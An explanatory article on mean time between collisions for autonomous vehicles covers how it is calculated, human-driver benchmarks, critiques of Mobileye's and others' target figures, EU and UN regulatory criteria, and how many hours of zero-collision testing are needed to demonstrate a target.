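# Mean time between collisions for autonomous vehicles: what it measures and how much driving it takes to demonstrate

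## What mean time between collisions measures

Mean time between collisions is the average number of hours an autonomous vehicle drives between collisions. An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver, at least on the roads and in the conditions its developer designed it for (its operating domain). Developers use the measure to report how reliable a vehicle is and to set how reliable it must be before release. Their targets range from around 100,000 hours to far more.

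The idea comes from reliability engineering. An engineer who wants the mean time between failures (MTBF) of a pump or a disk drive adds up the hours that many such machines have run and divides by the number of failures. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, apply the same division to driving by counting a collision as the failure. Writing M for the result:

M = total driving hours ÷ number of collisions

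The exposure is the amount of driving over which collisions are counted. Dividing it by the number of collisions gives an estimate of the mean time between collisions, M. This estimate is rough after only two or three collisions, but it approaches M as the exposure grows. The collision rate, λ = 1/M, is the expected number of collisions per hour. If M is 100,000 hours, λ is 0.00001 per hour.

The mean time between other events can also be measured, but it means something different. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) reports the mean time between interventions, the moments when automated driving gave way to manual control, in a four-month study at UC San Diego. Interventions are common, so this figure is much easier to collect than M. Calculating M from it requires also knowing how many of the interventions prevented a collision.

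### Collisions at random and at a constant rate

To get from M to a statement about a particular car or a particular test, engineers need a model of how collisions fall in time. The usual choice is the Poisson model. It assumes that the chance of a collision is the same in every hour of driving, and that one collision makes the next neither more nor less likely. Cut t hours of driving into n short, equal pieces. Each piece contains a collision with probability λt/n, so the car gets through all n pieces without one with probability (1 − λt/n)^n. As the pieces shrink, this expression approaches

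P(no collision in t hours) = exp(−λt) = exp(−t/M)

and the probability of exactly k collisions is exp(−t/M) × (t/M)^k ÷ k!.

The same reasoning works for distance. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, uses F for the chance of a failure in a single mile, so the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n. When F is around one in a hundred million, this is almost equal to exp(−Fn). Oboril and colleagues relate the collision rate to perception errors. In their model, a collision happens only when the car makes a perception error in a traffic situation where that error matters. If errors arrive as a Poisson process and each meets a dangerous situation with a fixed probability, the collision rate is the error rate multiplied by that probability.

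If M is 100,000 hours, which is 11.4 years of driving day and night, a car has a 37% chance of driving that long without a collision. This follows from setting t equal to M, which gives exp(−1), or about 0.37. If a thousand identical cars each drove 100,000 hours, on average 368 would have no collision, 368 would have exactly one, 184 would have two, and 80 would have three or more. Half the cars would have had their first collision by about 69,000 hours, and one in twelve would have had it within the first year of continuous driving. Under a constant rate, a car that has gone ten years without a collision has the same risk in the next hour as a new car.

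M is therefore an average over a fleet. If M is 100,000 hours, a car averaging 25 mph would cover 2.5 million miles in that time, more than almost any car ever drives. A thousand cars, each driving ten hours a day, reach 100,000 hours in ten days, so their operator should expect about one collision every ten days.

### Hours and miles

Engineers measure failure rates in hours because a car's cameras and computers keep running, and can fail, while the car waits at a red light. *Intel outlines AV limits of perception* (Spencer, 2021) reports that Amnon Shashua, chief executive of Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driving systems that Intel bought in 2017, said at a trade show that the company measures failure rates in hours of driving. Road agencies count miles because they estimate traffic from the number of vehicles that pass along stretches of road of known length, which gives the distance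 driven but not the time. The US road-safety agency NHTSA therefore publishes deaths and injuries per 100 million vehicle miles.

An average speed converts one into the other:

hours between collisions = miles between collisions ÷ average speed

One collision in 500,000 miles is thus one in 50,000 hours at 10 mph, one in 20,000 hours at 25 mph and one in about 8,300 hours at 60 mph. If the speed is wrong, M is wrong by the same factor. The right speed is the average, including stops, over the same driving in which the collisions happened, and hardly anyone measures it for a whole country.

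The choice of unit also affects which driving looks safe. The website Driverless Future, in a critique of the RAND report, argues that time may be a better basis than distance. Interstate highways carried about a quarter of US vehicle miles in 2015 but saw only about 12% of fatal accidents, so a developer who wants a high number of miles per collision can accumulate miles there quickly and at low risk. By these figures, other roads are about 2.4 times as deadly per mile as interstates. If traffic averages 60 mph on interstates and 30 mph elsewhere (speeds chosen only for illustration), the ratio per hour falls to about 1.2. An hour on an interstate is still a different test from an hour in a city centre. Developers can avoid converting between the units by logging both miles and hours, as the San Diego researchers did with their interventions.

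### Which collisions count, and whose

A value of M can be interpreted only if its author states the severity class, which defines which collisions count. The class could be all contacts, police-recorded collisions, collisions that set off an airbag, injury collisions or fatal collisions. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for vehicle electronics, has its own severity scale, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal). Developers do not agree on a class. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is still no common measure for comparing their safety claims because data reporting is inconsistent.

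The class of collision counted can change M by a factor of hundreds. National US data include only crashes reported to the police, as UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) points out. UMTRI, a transport research institute at the University of Michigan, therefore helped to instrument the cars of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco and recorded their crashes directly. *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, published by Cruise, a robotaxi company that worked on the study, reports that the drivers covered 5.6 million miles between 2016 and 2018, mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. They averaged one crash of any kind every 15,414 miles and one with a meaningful risk of injury every 85,027 miles. Cruise identified the crashes with a risk of injury mainly by the force of the impact. At 25 mph, these distances take about 620 and 3,400 hours.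 An autonomous vehicle with an M of 10,000 hours would be far better than these drivers if M included every scrape, but might be far worse than a human if M included only injuries.

Counting people instead of crashes also changes the result, because one crash can injure several people. Driverless Future objects to RAND's use of deaths per mile because the number of people who die in a fatal crash depends on much besides the driver.

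Mean time between collisions also depends on whether the count includes collisions the vehicle did not cause. A car hit from behind while stopped at a light, for example, could hardly have prevented the collision. Some developers count every collision, and others count only those their vehicle caused. To allow for fault, Cruise halved the human crash rate from one crash per 15,414 miles to one per 30,829, reasoning that most crashes involve two vehicles and that one driver is usually the main cause. The halving is valid here because the original rate covers every crash involving one of the observed drivers. The arithmetic is different for national totals, as Mobileye's figures below show.

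### Human drivers in the United States

Kalra and Paddock took their human benchmark from national data for 2013, which showed 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Because many injuries and crashes are never reported to the police, they also gave estimated totals of 103 injuries and 382 crashes over the same distance. The table converts these rates into hours at 25 mph, the RAND report's assumed speed for a test fleet, and adds current figures. Most of the 2024 rates are calculated from the counts and the 3,294 billion miles of driving in NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The tow-away count comes from NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025). The estimate of 13.1 million for all crashes, reported or not, comes from the non-profit National Safety Council (NSC).

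| Event | 2013, per 100 million miles | Hours between events at 25 mph | 2024, per 100 million miles | Hours between events at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 3.67 million | 1.19 | 3.36 million |
| Fatal crash | – | – | 1.10 | 3.63 million |
| Non-fatal injury crash | – | – | 50.9 | 78,600 |
| Reported injury (per person) | 77 | 51,900 | 73.5 | 54,400 |
| Injury, with unreported ones (per person) | 103 | 38,800 | – | – |
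| Crash with a car towed away, or a pedestrian or cyclist hurt | – | – | 87.4 | 45,800 |
| Police-reported crash | 190 | 21,100 | 188 | 21,300 |
| Crash, with unreported ones | 382 | 10,500 | 398 | 10,100 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 300, even though they describe the same drivers on the same roads. The rates cover every kind of motor vehicle, including motorcycles. Motorcyclists die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall, so a benchmark for cars alone would be somewhat stricter.

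Reported crashes and injuries per mile were almost the same in 2024 as in 2013, but the death rate has fluctuated. According to Kalra and Paddock, it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* puts it at 1.34 in 2022, before it fell again. At 25 mph, the mean time between deaths rose from 2.3 million hours to 3.7 million, fell to 3.0 million, and then rose to 3.4 million. The improvement seems to be continuing. Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026) gives NHTSA's early estimate of 36,640 deaths for 2025, down from 39,254 the year before. Rates vary as much by place as over time. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, found that the injury-crash rate on freeways alone was about three and a half times as high in Atlanta as in Phoenix.

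### The German motorway figure

As a second human benchmark, Oboril and colleagues put the mean time between severe or fatal accidents on German motorways at 1.3 × 10^5 hours. They convert the 252.8 billion kilometres driven on these roads in 2019 to 2.53 billion hours by assuming a speed of 100 km/h. Dividing by 19,980 accidents gives 126,500 hours.

The arithmetic is sound, but the severity class is wrong. In Destatis' *Verkehrsunfälle Zeitreihen* (2021), the time series of the German statistical office, 19,980 is the number of motorway accidents with any personal injury, down to the slightest. The office's provisional figures for the year, in Destatis' *Verkehrsunfälle* (2020), show 356 people killed on motorways and 5,835 seriously injured, which means that they spent at least 24 hours in hospital. A severe or fatal accident needs at least one such person, so there can have been no more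 than 6,191 of them. The interval between them was then at least 408,000 hours, over three times the published figure. (The hospital criterion and the ISO classes do not match exactly, but an accident with only light injuries is severe on neither.)

The same 2.53 billion hours can be used to calculate M for other classes of accident. Police recorded 177,327 motorway accidents of all kinds, or one every 14,300 hours. There were at most 356 fatal accidents, so the mean time between them was at least 7.1 million hours. The figure of 1.3 × 10^5 hours is usable if it is labelled as the mean time between accidents with any injury.

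### Two routes to 50,000 hours

The most widely repeated figure for human drivers' mean time between collisions is probably Shashua's 50,000 hours, and he argues that an autonomous vehicle should do 1,000 times better. He has derived the 50,000-hour figure in two ways.

In 2020, in Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, he divided 3.2 trillion miles of annual US driving by 6 million accidents to get one accident per 533,000 miles or so. At an average of 10 mph, that distance takes about 53,000 hours, which he rounded to 50,000. In January 2021, as Spencer reports, he started with one crash per 500,000 miles. He assumed that the driver is at fault in only half of all crashes, which raised the distance to a million miles, and divided by 20 mph to get 50,000 hours again. The second estimate doesn't confirm the first, because he had doubled both the distance and the speed, and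 the two changes cancel.

He also described the 6 million differently, as "accidents with injuries" in 2020 and as "crashes" in 2021. The later wording is correct. Of the 6.18 million crashes that police reported in 2024, NHTSA counts 1.68 million with non-fatal injuries, 36,297 with deaths and 4.47 million with only property damage. Earlier years look similar, and Driverless Future gives 1.7 million crashes with personal injury for 2015. If Shashua had divided by the number of injury crashes, he would have got about 190,000 hours at his 10 mph.

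Halving the crashes to allow for fault is also a mistake, because Shashua's starting figure of 500,000 miles already allows for it. According to NSC, the 6.18 million reported crashes of 2024 involved 10.9 million vehicles, so a vehicle was in a reported crash once every 301,000 miles, whether or not its driver was at fault. If each crash has one driver who is mainly to blame, a driver causes a crash once every 533,000 miles, which is total miles divided by total crashes. Halving the crashes again leaves half of them with nobody to blame. Without that step, Shashua's 2021 calculation gives 25,000 hours.

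Shashua's figure of 50,000 hours between crashes assumes an average speed of 10 mph. That may suit the city shuttles he had in mind in 2020, but the crashes he counted happened in traffic across the whole country, much of it on fast roads. At 10 mph, driving 3.2 trillion miles would take 320 billion hours, which is more than two and a half hours a day for every inhabitant of the United States. At 25 mph, the interval is about 21,000 hours for a reported crash and 79,000 for a non-fatal injury crash. His figure falls between the two and doesn't match either type of crash. A target of 1,000 times human performance is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean 21 million hours between reported crashes or 79 million between injury crashes.

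## How developers and regulators choose a target interval

A developer can set a target for M by matching the interval for human drivers, multiplying that interval by some factor, working back from the size of the planned fleet, or borrowing a figure from aviation. Mobileye has used all four methods. The resulting targets differ by factors of hundreds. Regulators have mostly avoided naming a number.

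### Parity with human drivers, and multiples of it

An autonomous vehicle at parity collides as often as human drivers would over the same driving, so replacing them does no extra harm. On a web page about its safety methodology, Mobileye recommends parity as a starting point for regulation. The regulator would first define what counts as a failure, then set an acceptable mean time between failures, initially roughly that of human drivers.

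A target interval based on human driving depends on which drivers are counted. National crash rates include drivers who were drunk or texting, and a regulator could reasonably base the target on sober, attentive drivers instead. Their interval must be longer than the average, but it is hard to say by how much because traffic counts do not separate sober drivers from drunk ones.

Other developers want a margin over the human figure. Oboril and colleagues, who work at Intel and Mobileye, call 10 to 100 times better than a human "a good target". With a human interval of 10^5 hours, this gives a target of 10^6 to 10^7 hours. In support they quote the German transport ministry, which would license automated systems only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Any factor above one would meet that condition, so the range of 10 to 100 is the researchers' own judgement.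 A margin is still useful in practice because it allows for errors in the benchmark. A wrong speed or severity class can easily shift the human figure by a factor of three.

The severity class matters even more here. The human figure of 10^5 hours describes injury accidents, but Oboril and colleagues define the vehicle's failures as collisions. A car with an M of 10^6 hours would be 70 times better than human drivers when compared with the 14,300 hours between German motorway accidents of all kinds, but at most two and a half times better when compared with the 408,000 hours or more between severe or fatal ones.

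### Working back from the size of the fleet

Shashua's factor of 1,000 comes from asking how often the operator of a large fleet would have to deal with a collision. The calculation is

days between collisions = M ÷ (number of cars × hours each car drives per day)

In Mobileye's 2020 article, Shashua imagines a fleet of 100,000 robotic shuttles, which he considers enough for a few dozen cities. Each shuttle drives five hours a day, so the fleet drives 500,000 hours daily. His figure for human drivers is 50,000 hours between collisions. A vehicle 10 times better has a mean time between collisions of 500,000 hours, so the fleet has one collision a day. At 100 times better, the fleet has one every ten days, and at 1,000 times better, one every hundred days. (Shashua rounds ten days to a week and a hundred days to a quarter of a year.) The table repeats his calculation for a smaller and a larger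 fleet.

| Vehicle compared with Shashua's human figure | M, hours | 10,000 cars | 100,000 cars | 1 million cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50,000 | 1 a day | 10 a day | 100 a day |
| 10 times better | 500,000 | 1 in 10 days | 1 a day | 10 a day |
| 100 times better | 5 million | 1 in 100 days | 1 in 10 days | 1 a day |
| 1,000 times better | 50 million | 1 in 1,000 days | 1 in 100 days | 1 in 10 days |

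Shashua considers a collision a day unbearable for an operator, "both financially and publicly", and concludes that 1,000 times is the minimum a large fleet can accept. Even then, under the Poisson model, a fleet that averages one collision every 100 days has only a 40% chance of getting through a given quarter without one, and a 23% chance of having two or more.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, makes the same argument for Intel with a million cars. He calculates that they would have an accident every hour if M were 10^6 hours, then considers a goal of 10^7 hours. The hourly figure is correct only if every car drives day and night. If each drove five hours a day, as Shashua assumes, they would have five accidents a day. Weast also equates 10 million hours at 30 mph with 30 billion miles, but the correct figure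 is 300 million.

How alarming these intervals are again depends on the severity class. An operator can accept a scraped bumper every day, but probably not an injury every day. If Shashua's 100,000 cars averaged 25 mph and had fatal crashes at the 2024 rate for US drivers, the fleet would have one about once a week. If the cars were 10 times better, it would have one every 73 days; at 100 times better, every two years; and at 1,000 times better, every 20 years. An operator more concerned about deaths than minor damage might therefore settle for a factor of 100.

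The public, by contrast, cares about the total number of people hurt. Shashua grants that it would be a huge achievement for society if all cars were 10 times better. By his figures, the fleet drives 182.5 million hours a year, and human drivers, at one collision per 50,000 hours, would have 3,650 collisions in that time. Vehicles 10 times better would have 365, and vehicles 1,000 times better would have about 4. The first tenfold improvement therefore prevents 3,285 collisions a year, and a further hundredfold improvement prevents another 361.

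Waiting for the better vehicle can therefore cause more collisions than it prevents. Suppose an operator holds back a fleet that is 10 times better than human drivers until it is 1,000 times better, and people drive those hours in the meantime. Each year of waiting leads to 3,285 extra collisions, and the improved fleet needs about nine years to make up for them.

The fleet argument also makes the target interval depend, oddly, on how many companies own the cars. If ten companies ran 10,000 cars each instead of one company running 100,000, each would have a tenth as many collisions and, by Shashua's reasoning, could accept a vehicle that collides ten times as often. Passengers and pedestrians would then face ten times the risk, because the risk to a passenger in any hour depends only on M.

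A stricter target could still serve the public as well as the operator. If frequent collisions led a city to ban the cars, the city would lose their benefit, so a stricter target could reduce total harm by preventing a ban. Whether it would depends on how people react to collisions, which cannot be determined from Shashua's arithmetic.

### The figure borrowed from aviation

The strictest well-known target for deaths comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). The paper puts the probability of a fatality at 10^-6 per hour of human driving and calls it "reasonable to assume" that society would accept machines only at a rate a thousand times lower, which is 10^-9 per hour, or one death in a billion hours. It also introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances and yielding,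 designed so that a car that follows them never causes a collision. The target is part of the case for RSS, because demonstrating a rate of 10^-9 by road testing alone would take far too long.

The only support for the number is a footnote, in which the authors write that the fatality rate of airbags and aviation standards inspired it. They add that 10^-9 is the probability that a wing will spontaneously detach from an aircraft in mid-air, but they give no figure for airbags.

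The probability of losing an aircraft wing is a poor basis for a car's safety target because it covers the failure of one part, whereas the target covers every way the car might kill someone. If an airliner had a hundred parts whose failure would be equally disastrous, each with a failure probability of 10^-9 per hour, the chance of a disaster from any of them would be about 10^-7 per hour. On that illustrative count, the comparable target for a car would be a hundred times less strict than one based on the wing alone. A detached wing could also kill 150 people at once, while a fatal crash on US roads kills 1.08 on average.

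Wings also fail for reasons that engineers can largely calculate and test on the ground. Cars collide partly because of what other drivers do, and the 2017 paper stresses this with the example of a car in a middle lane that cannot escape if its neighbours swerve into it. The paper therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident, which is a narrower aim than a car that is never in a fatal one. Its figure of 10^-6 for human drivers includes accidents they did not cause.

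That human figure is also too high. At the paper's assumed speed of 30 mph, the 2024 US death rate comes to about 3.6 × 10^-7 per hour, so the target of 10^-9 is about 360 times lower, not 1,000 times. If all US traffic met the target, about 110 people would die on the roads each year instead of 39,254. Aviation shows that people can come to expect very low risks from machines they do not control, but 10^-9 remains a guess about what the public will tolerate.

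### Numerical criteria in law

EU law gives a non-binding target of 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation for bringing a fully automated vehicle to market. The figure appears as an "indicative" criterion in a footnote to the 2022 text of Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles such as shuttles in a fixed area, vehicles that run between two hubs, and cars that park themselves. Point 7.1.1 of Annex II requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data where available, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art. In March, the European Commission (2026) amended the regulation, revising, among other things, how manufacturers must control their suppliers' safety management.

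A rate of 10^-7 per hour is one death in 10 million hours, about three times the interval between deaths for US human drivers at 25 mph. At that rate, Shashua's fleet of 100,000 cars would cause about 18 deaths a year, compared with one every five and a half years at 10^-9. The Commission based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU, so it is essentially the human-driver rate rounded to a power of ten.

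Guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, gives the number even less weight. It presents 10^-7 as an example and notes that the underlying data leave out how competent and careful drivers perform, which under the regulation should be considered where such data exist. Manufacturers may instead use an injury rate, a collision rate or the energy of impact, if they can show that safety is at least as high as for similar services in the same surroundings. The JRC also lets them take into account the public's low tolerance of crashes by automated vehicles, which brings an argument like Shashua's into the approval process.

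The target then depends heavily on the data a manufacturer picks. In its comments on the draft, the ETSC, a European road-safety organisation, objected that a company might judge a self-parking car by decades-old national averages for other kinds of vehicle. A car moving slowly through a garage should kill far fewer people per hour than one on a country road, so that benchmark would be very easy to beat. The ETSC asked for recent data from the same service and area. In France, the government transport directorate DGITM (2022) calculated reference accident rates by vehicle type from the national accident database, with urban public transport as a separate category.

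The United Nations has gone further towards a common rule but has not set a numerical target. Its vehicle-regulation forum prepared two parallel texts: a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a global technical regulation that other countries, including the United States, can adapt. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, finds no quantitative performance requirement in the draft global text. The draft provides that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this requires an infinite M for collisions that the vehicle causes, which no test could confirm. In practice, the manufacturer has to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. According to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website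 that follows vehicle rules, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that both texts rely more on safety cases, management systems and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria.

When the forum adopted the rules in June 2026, UN News (2026) reported that they require automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard is higher than parity with the average driver, but it doesn't specify a collision rate. The regulation is not yet in force. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months.

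US federal law sets no target either. US vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own compliance, but as of March 2026 no federal standard covered automated driving, according to Sidley. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, requested comments on the UN draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), partly to inform possible US rules. In July it began updating its voluntary guidance. The possible chapters listed in the GlobalAutoRegs summary (2026) include safety cases and verification, but none covers an acceptable collision rate. Comments are open until July 2027.

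China is writing a national regulation based on the UN draft. According to the record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the Chinese version adds more detailed provisions. The record does not mention a maximum collision rate among them.

The proposals are easier to compare when converted to the same type of event. US police recorded about 158 crashes for every road death in 2024. The table applies that ratio to each target and treats "collision" as a police-reported crash. The conversion is rough because automated vehicles may have a different mix of mild and severe crashes.

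| Target | Event it refers to | Hours between reported crashes | Hours between deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drivers in 2024, at 25 mph | – | 21,300 | 3.4 million |
| EU indicative criterion | Death | 63,000 | 10 million |
| Oboril and colleagues | Collision | 1 to 10 million | 160 million to 1.6 billion |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | Death | 6.3 million | 1 billion |
| Mobileye, 2020 | Collision | 50 million | 7.9 billion |

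Mobileye's 2020 target is about 800 times as strict as the EU's indicative criterion and about eight times as strict as the 10^-9 per hour that Shashua proposed in 2017.

### Whether an average interval is enough

Mobileye's public position had changed by 2024. Shashua had earlier called a mean time between failures 1,000 times better than the human one a must, but in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require one at least as good as the human one. They consider a high mean time between failures critical but not sufficient. They also require the system to eliminate unreasonable risk, and they want its provider to be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

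They argue that matching the human average is a modest achievement for a machine, because illegal and careless driving causes many of the collisions in that average, and a computer cannot drive drunk or be distracted by texting. They also point out that society judges drivers by their conduct as well as their accidents, so a driver who regularly runs red lights is considered reckless even in a year without a crash.

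An average can hide behaviour of this kind when the situation that exposes it is rare. In a 2025 talk covered in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*, Shashua gave a baby lying on the road as an example of an unreasonable risk and two tyres going flat at once as an example of a reasonable one. Suppose a car has an M of 500,000 hours before accounting for a flaw that makes it drive over any baby lying in its path. If it meets one every 100 million hours (a frequency chosen for illustration), counting those collisions lowers M only to about 497,500 hours, a change no realistic road test would detect. But engineers could reproduce the failure on a test track in an afternoon, and few people would excuse a company that had not tested for it.

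Errors are harder to define in driving decisions than in perception, because whether the vehicle should have yielded to another is partly a matter of opinion, while whether there was a car ahead is a matter of fact. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street lined with parked cars. A vehicle slow enough to stop for any child who might dart out on an electric bike would block traffic, and no human drives that way. People accept some risk there to get around, and Mobileye wants regulators to specify formally how much is acceptable.

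The argument for judging vehicles by total harm is that victims are hurt equally badly whether or not the collision was easy to avoid. Suppose one vehicle has 500 injury collisions per billion hours, all of them hard to avoid, and another has 100, ten of which any attentive driver would have avoided. Choosing the first because it never makes easily avoidable mistakes would mean 400 more injury collisions per billion hours. The second would do better on the German ministry's test of whether harm is reduced.

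Mobileye could reply that the ten blunders are the easiest collisions to remove, so the proper comparison is with the second vehicle after repair. That is convincing if the repair takes a week, but if it takes a year, people drive themselves in the meantime and the delay does the same kind of harm as in the fleet example. A stronger objection to relying on the total is that it can fall while some people become less safe, for instance if passengers have fewer injuries and pedestrians have more. Reporting a separate average interval for each group would reveal this, so the objection doesn't require abandoning averages.

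A ban on unreasonable risk cannot replace a target for the mean time between collisions. A vehicle might handle every hazard its developers foresaw and still crash more often than human drivers do, because of hazards the developers did not foresee. Mobileye is therefore right to keep both requirements.

Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the two tests, since it sells driving systems. Matching human drivers is statistically far easier to demonstrate than being 1,000 times better, and Mobileye already has a definition of reasonable driving in RSS, its own model. Weast describes RSS as open and technology-neutral, which would let competitors use it too. Combining the two tests does not depend on Mobileye, however. The EU regulation of 2022 already requires a vehicle to be free of unreasonable safety risks "when compared with comparable transport services", and leaves it to the manufacturer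 to propose the measure.

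## How many hours of driving it takes to demonstrate an interval

The most direct way to show that a vehicle meets a target for M is to drive it for several times M and count the collisions. To demonstrate an M of 100,000 hours with 95% confidence, a fleet must drive about 300,000 hours without a collision, and longer if it has any. To measure that M to within 20%, it must drive nearly 10 million hours. These figures follow from the Poisson model, so they hold only if the collision rate stays constant during the test.

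### The zero-collision test

In the simplest test, the tester sets a number of hours, T, and passes the vehicle only if it drives them all without a collision. A vehicle whose mean time between collisions is M manages this with probability exp(−T/M). The tester chooses T so that a vehicle that only just misses the target has little chance of passing by luck. If C is the confidence level, that chance is 1 − C:

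exp(−T/M) = 1 − C

T = −ln(1 − C) × M

The multiplier −ln(1 − C) is 2.30 at 90% confidence, 3.00 at 95% and 4.61 at 99%. For an M of 100,000 hours, the test therefore takes about 230,000, 300,000 or 461,000 hours of driving. Going from 95% to 99% confidence reduces the chance of passing by luck from 5% to 1% and requires about 50% more driving.

Kalra and Paddock use the same formula in miles. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, the distance is n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R). The formula also appears in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when a driving system works as its engineers intended. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard's example is automatic emergency braking, where the formula gives the distance a car must drive without braking for no reason.

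A 95% confidence level means that a vehicle whose true interval is shorter than required has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. If 20 companies each tested a vehicle with a true interval just under 100,000 hours, on average one of them would pass. A vehicle with a true interval of 50,000 hours would have a one in 400 chance. The confidence level is not the probability that a vehicle that passed meets the requirement, which also depends on what engineers knew about the vehicle beforehand. Bayesian methods take that knowledge into account.

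Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, demonstrating an interval of 100,000 hours takes only 69,000 hours of driving, but half of the vehicles that fall just short of that interval would pass the test.

Many cars can share the driving. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, says that if the failure rate is constant, ten machines running for 100 hours each provide the same evidence as one running for 1,000. The table shows how long the test takes at 95% confidence for two fleets. One is the RAND report's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, which drives 876,000 hours a year. The other drives 4 million miles a week, slightly less than the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reported in March. At 25 mph, this second fleet drives 160,000 hours a week.

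| Target M, hours | Hours without a collision | Miles at 25 mph | Years for 100 cars driving nonstop | Years at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 749,000 | 0.034 | 0.0036 |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 7.5 million | 0.34 | 0.036 |
| 1 million | 3 million | 75 million | 3.4 | 0.36 |
| 10 million | 30 million | 749 million | 34 | 3.6 |
| 100 million | 300 million | 7.5 billion | 342 | 36 |
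| 1 billion | 3 billion | 75 billion | 3,420 | 359 |

A hundred cars can demonstrate an M of 100,000 hours in about four months, and the larger fleet can in 13 days. Demonstrating the EU's indicative criterion of one death in 10 million hours would take the hundred cars 34 years and the larger fleet less than four. Mobileye's 2020 target of 50 million hours between collisions would take the hundred cars 171 years and the larger fleet 18. For one death in a billion hours, the target that Mobileye borrowed from aviation, the larger fleet would need more than 300 years.

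A company can hardly run the larger fleet without carrying paying passengers, so it would show that the vehicle meets the stricter targets only long after releasing it.

### Why driving M hours is too little

It is tempting to think that a car that has driven 100,000 hours without a collision has demonstrated an M of 100,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove otherwise in Lemma 1 of their 2017 paper. Suppose that each hour of driving brings a collision with probability p, independently of the others, and that p is below 0.1. The vehicle then drives 1/p hours, which is its mean time between collisions. The chance that it has no collision is

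(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ exp(−2) ≈ 0.135

The proof uses the fact that 1 − p is at least exp(−2p) when p is this small. Raising both sides to the power 1/p gives the bound. The bound is loose, since the actual chance is 35% when p is 0.1 and approaches the Poisson model's 37% as p gets smaller.

The paper concludes that any fixed rule based on the driving record that approves a perfect vehicle after M hours will also approve an inadequate one in about 37% of tests. That is how often the inadequate vehicle drives M hours without a collision, which makes its record identical to the perfect vehicle's. Driving M hours without a collision therefore demonstrates an interval of M with only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, it demonstrates an interval of about M/3.

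Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues overlook this factor of three in their examples. They first say that demonstrating a fatality rate of 10^-6 per hour takes more than 10^6 hours of driving, but then treat exactly 10^6 hours, or 30 million miles at 30 mph, as enough evidence. They calculate 30 billion miles for a rate of 10^-9 in the same way. At 95% confidence, the correct distances are 90 million and 90 billion miles, which strengthens their case that road testing alone cannot demonstrate such a target. They add that a change to the planning software would force the test to start again.

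### Good vehicles often fail

The zero-collision test protects the public well against bad vehicles, but it also fails many good ones. Its power, the probability that it passes a vehicle whose true interval is M_true, is

power = exp(−T/M_true) = (1 − C)^(M/M_true)

Demonstrating an interval of 100,000 hours at 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours of driving without a collision. A vehicle with a true interval of 300,000 hours averages one collision in that time, so it passes only 37% of the time. A vehicle with a true interval of 1,000,000 hours passes 74% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the true interval must be 13.4 times the target, or about 1.3 million hours.

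A failed zero-collision test is therefore weak evidence that a vehicle falls short. The tester can make the test fairer by allowing some collisions, provided the driving lasts longer. If the vehicle may have up to k collisions, T has to satisfy

exp(−T/M) × [1 + T/M + (T/M)² ÷ 2! + … + (T/M)^k ÷ k!] = 1 − C

The left-hand side is the probability that a vehicle with an interval of M has k collisions or fewer. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the zero-collision test. For larger k there is no simple formula for T, so NIST publishes a table of multipliers. The next table gives NIST's multipliers for 95% confidence, with the resulting test lengths and calculated pass rates for a target of 100,000 hours.

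| Collisions allowed | Multiplier of M | Test length, hours | Pass rate if true M is 200,000 hours | If 300,000 | If 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300,000 | 22% | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474,000 | 31% | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 630,000 | 39% | 65% | 97% |
| 4 | 9.15 | 915,000 | 52% | 81% | over 99% |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.7 million | 77% | 97% | over 99% |

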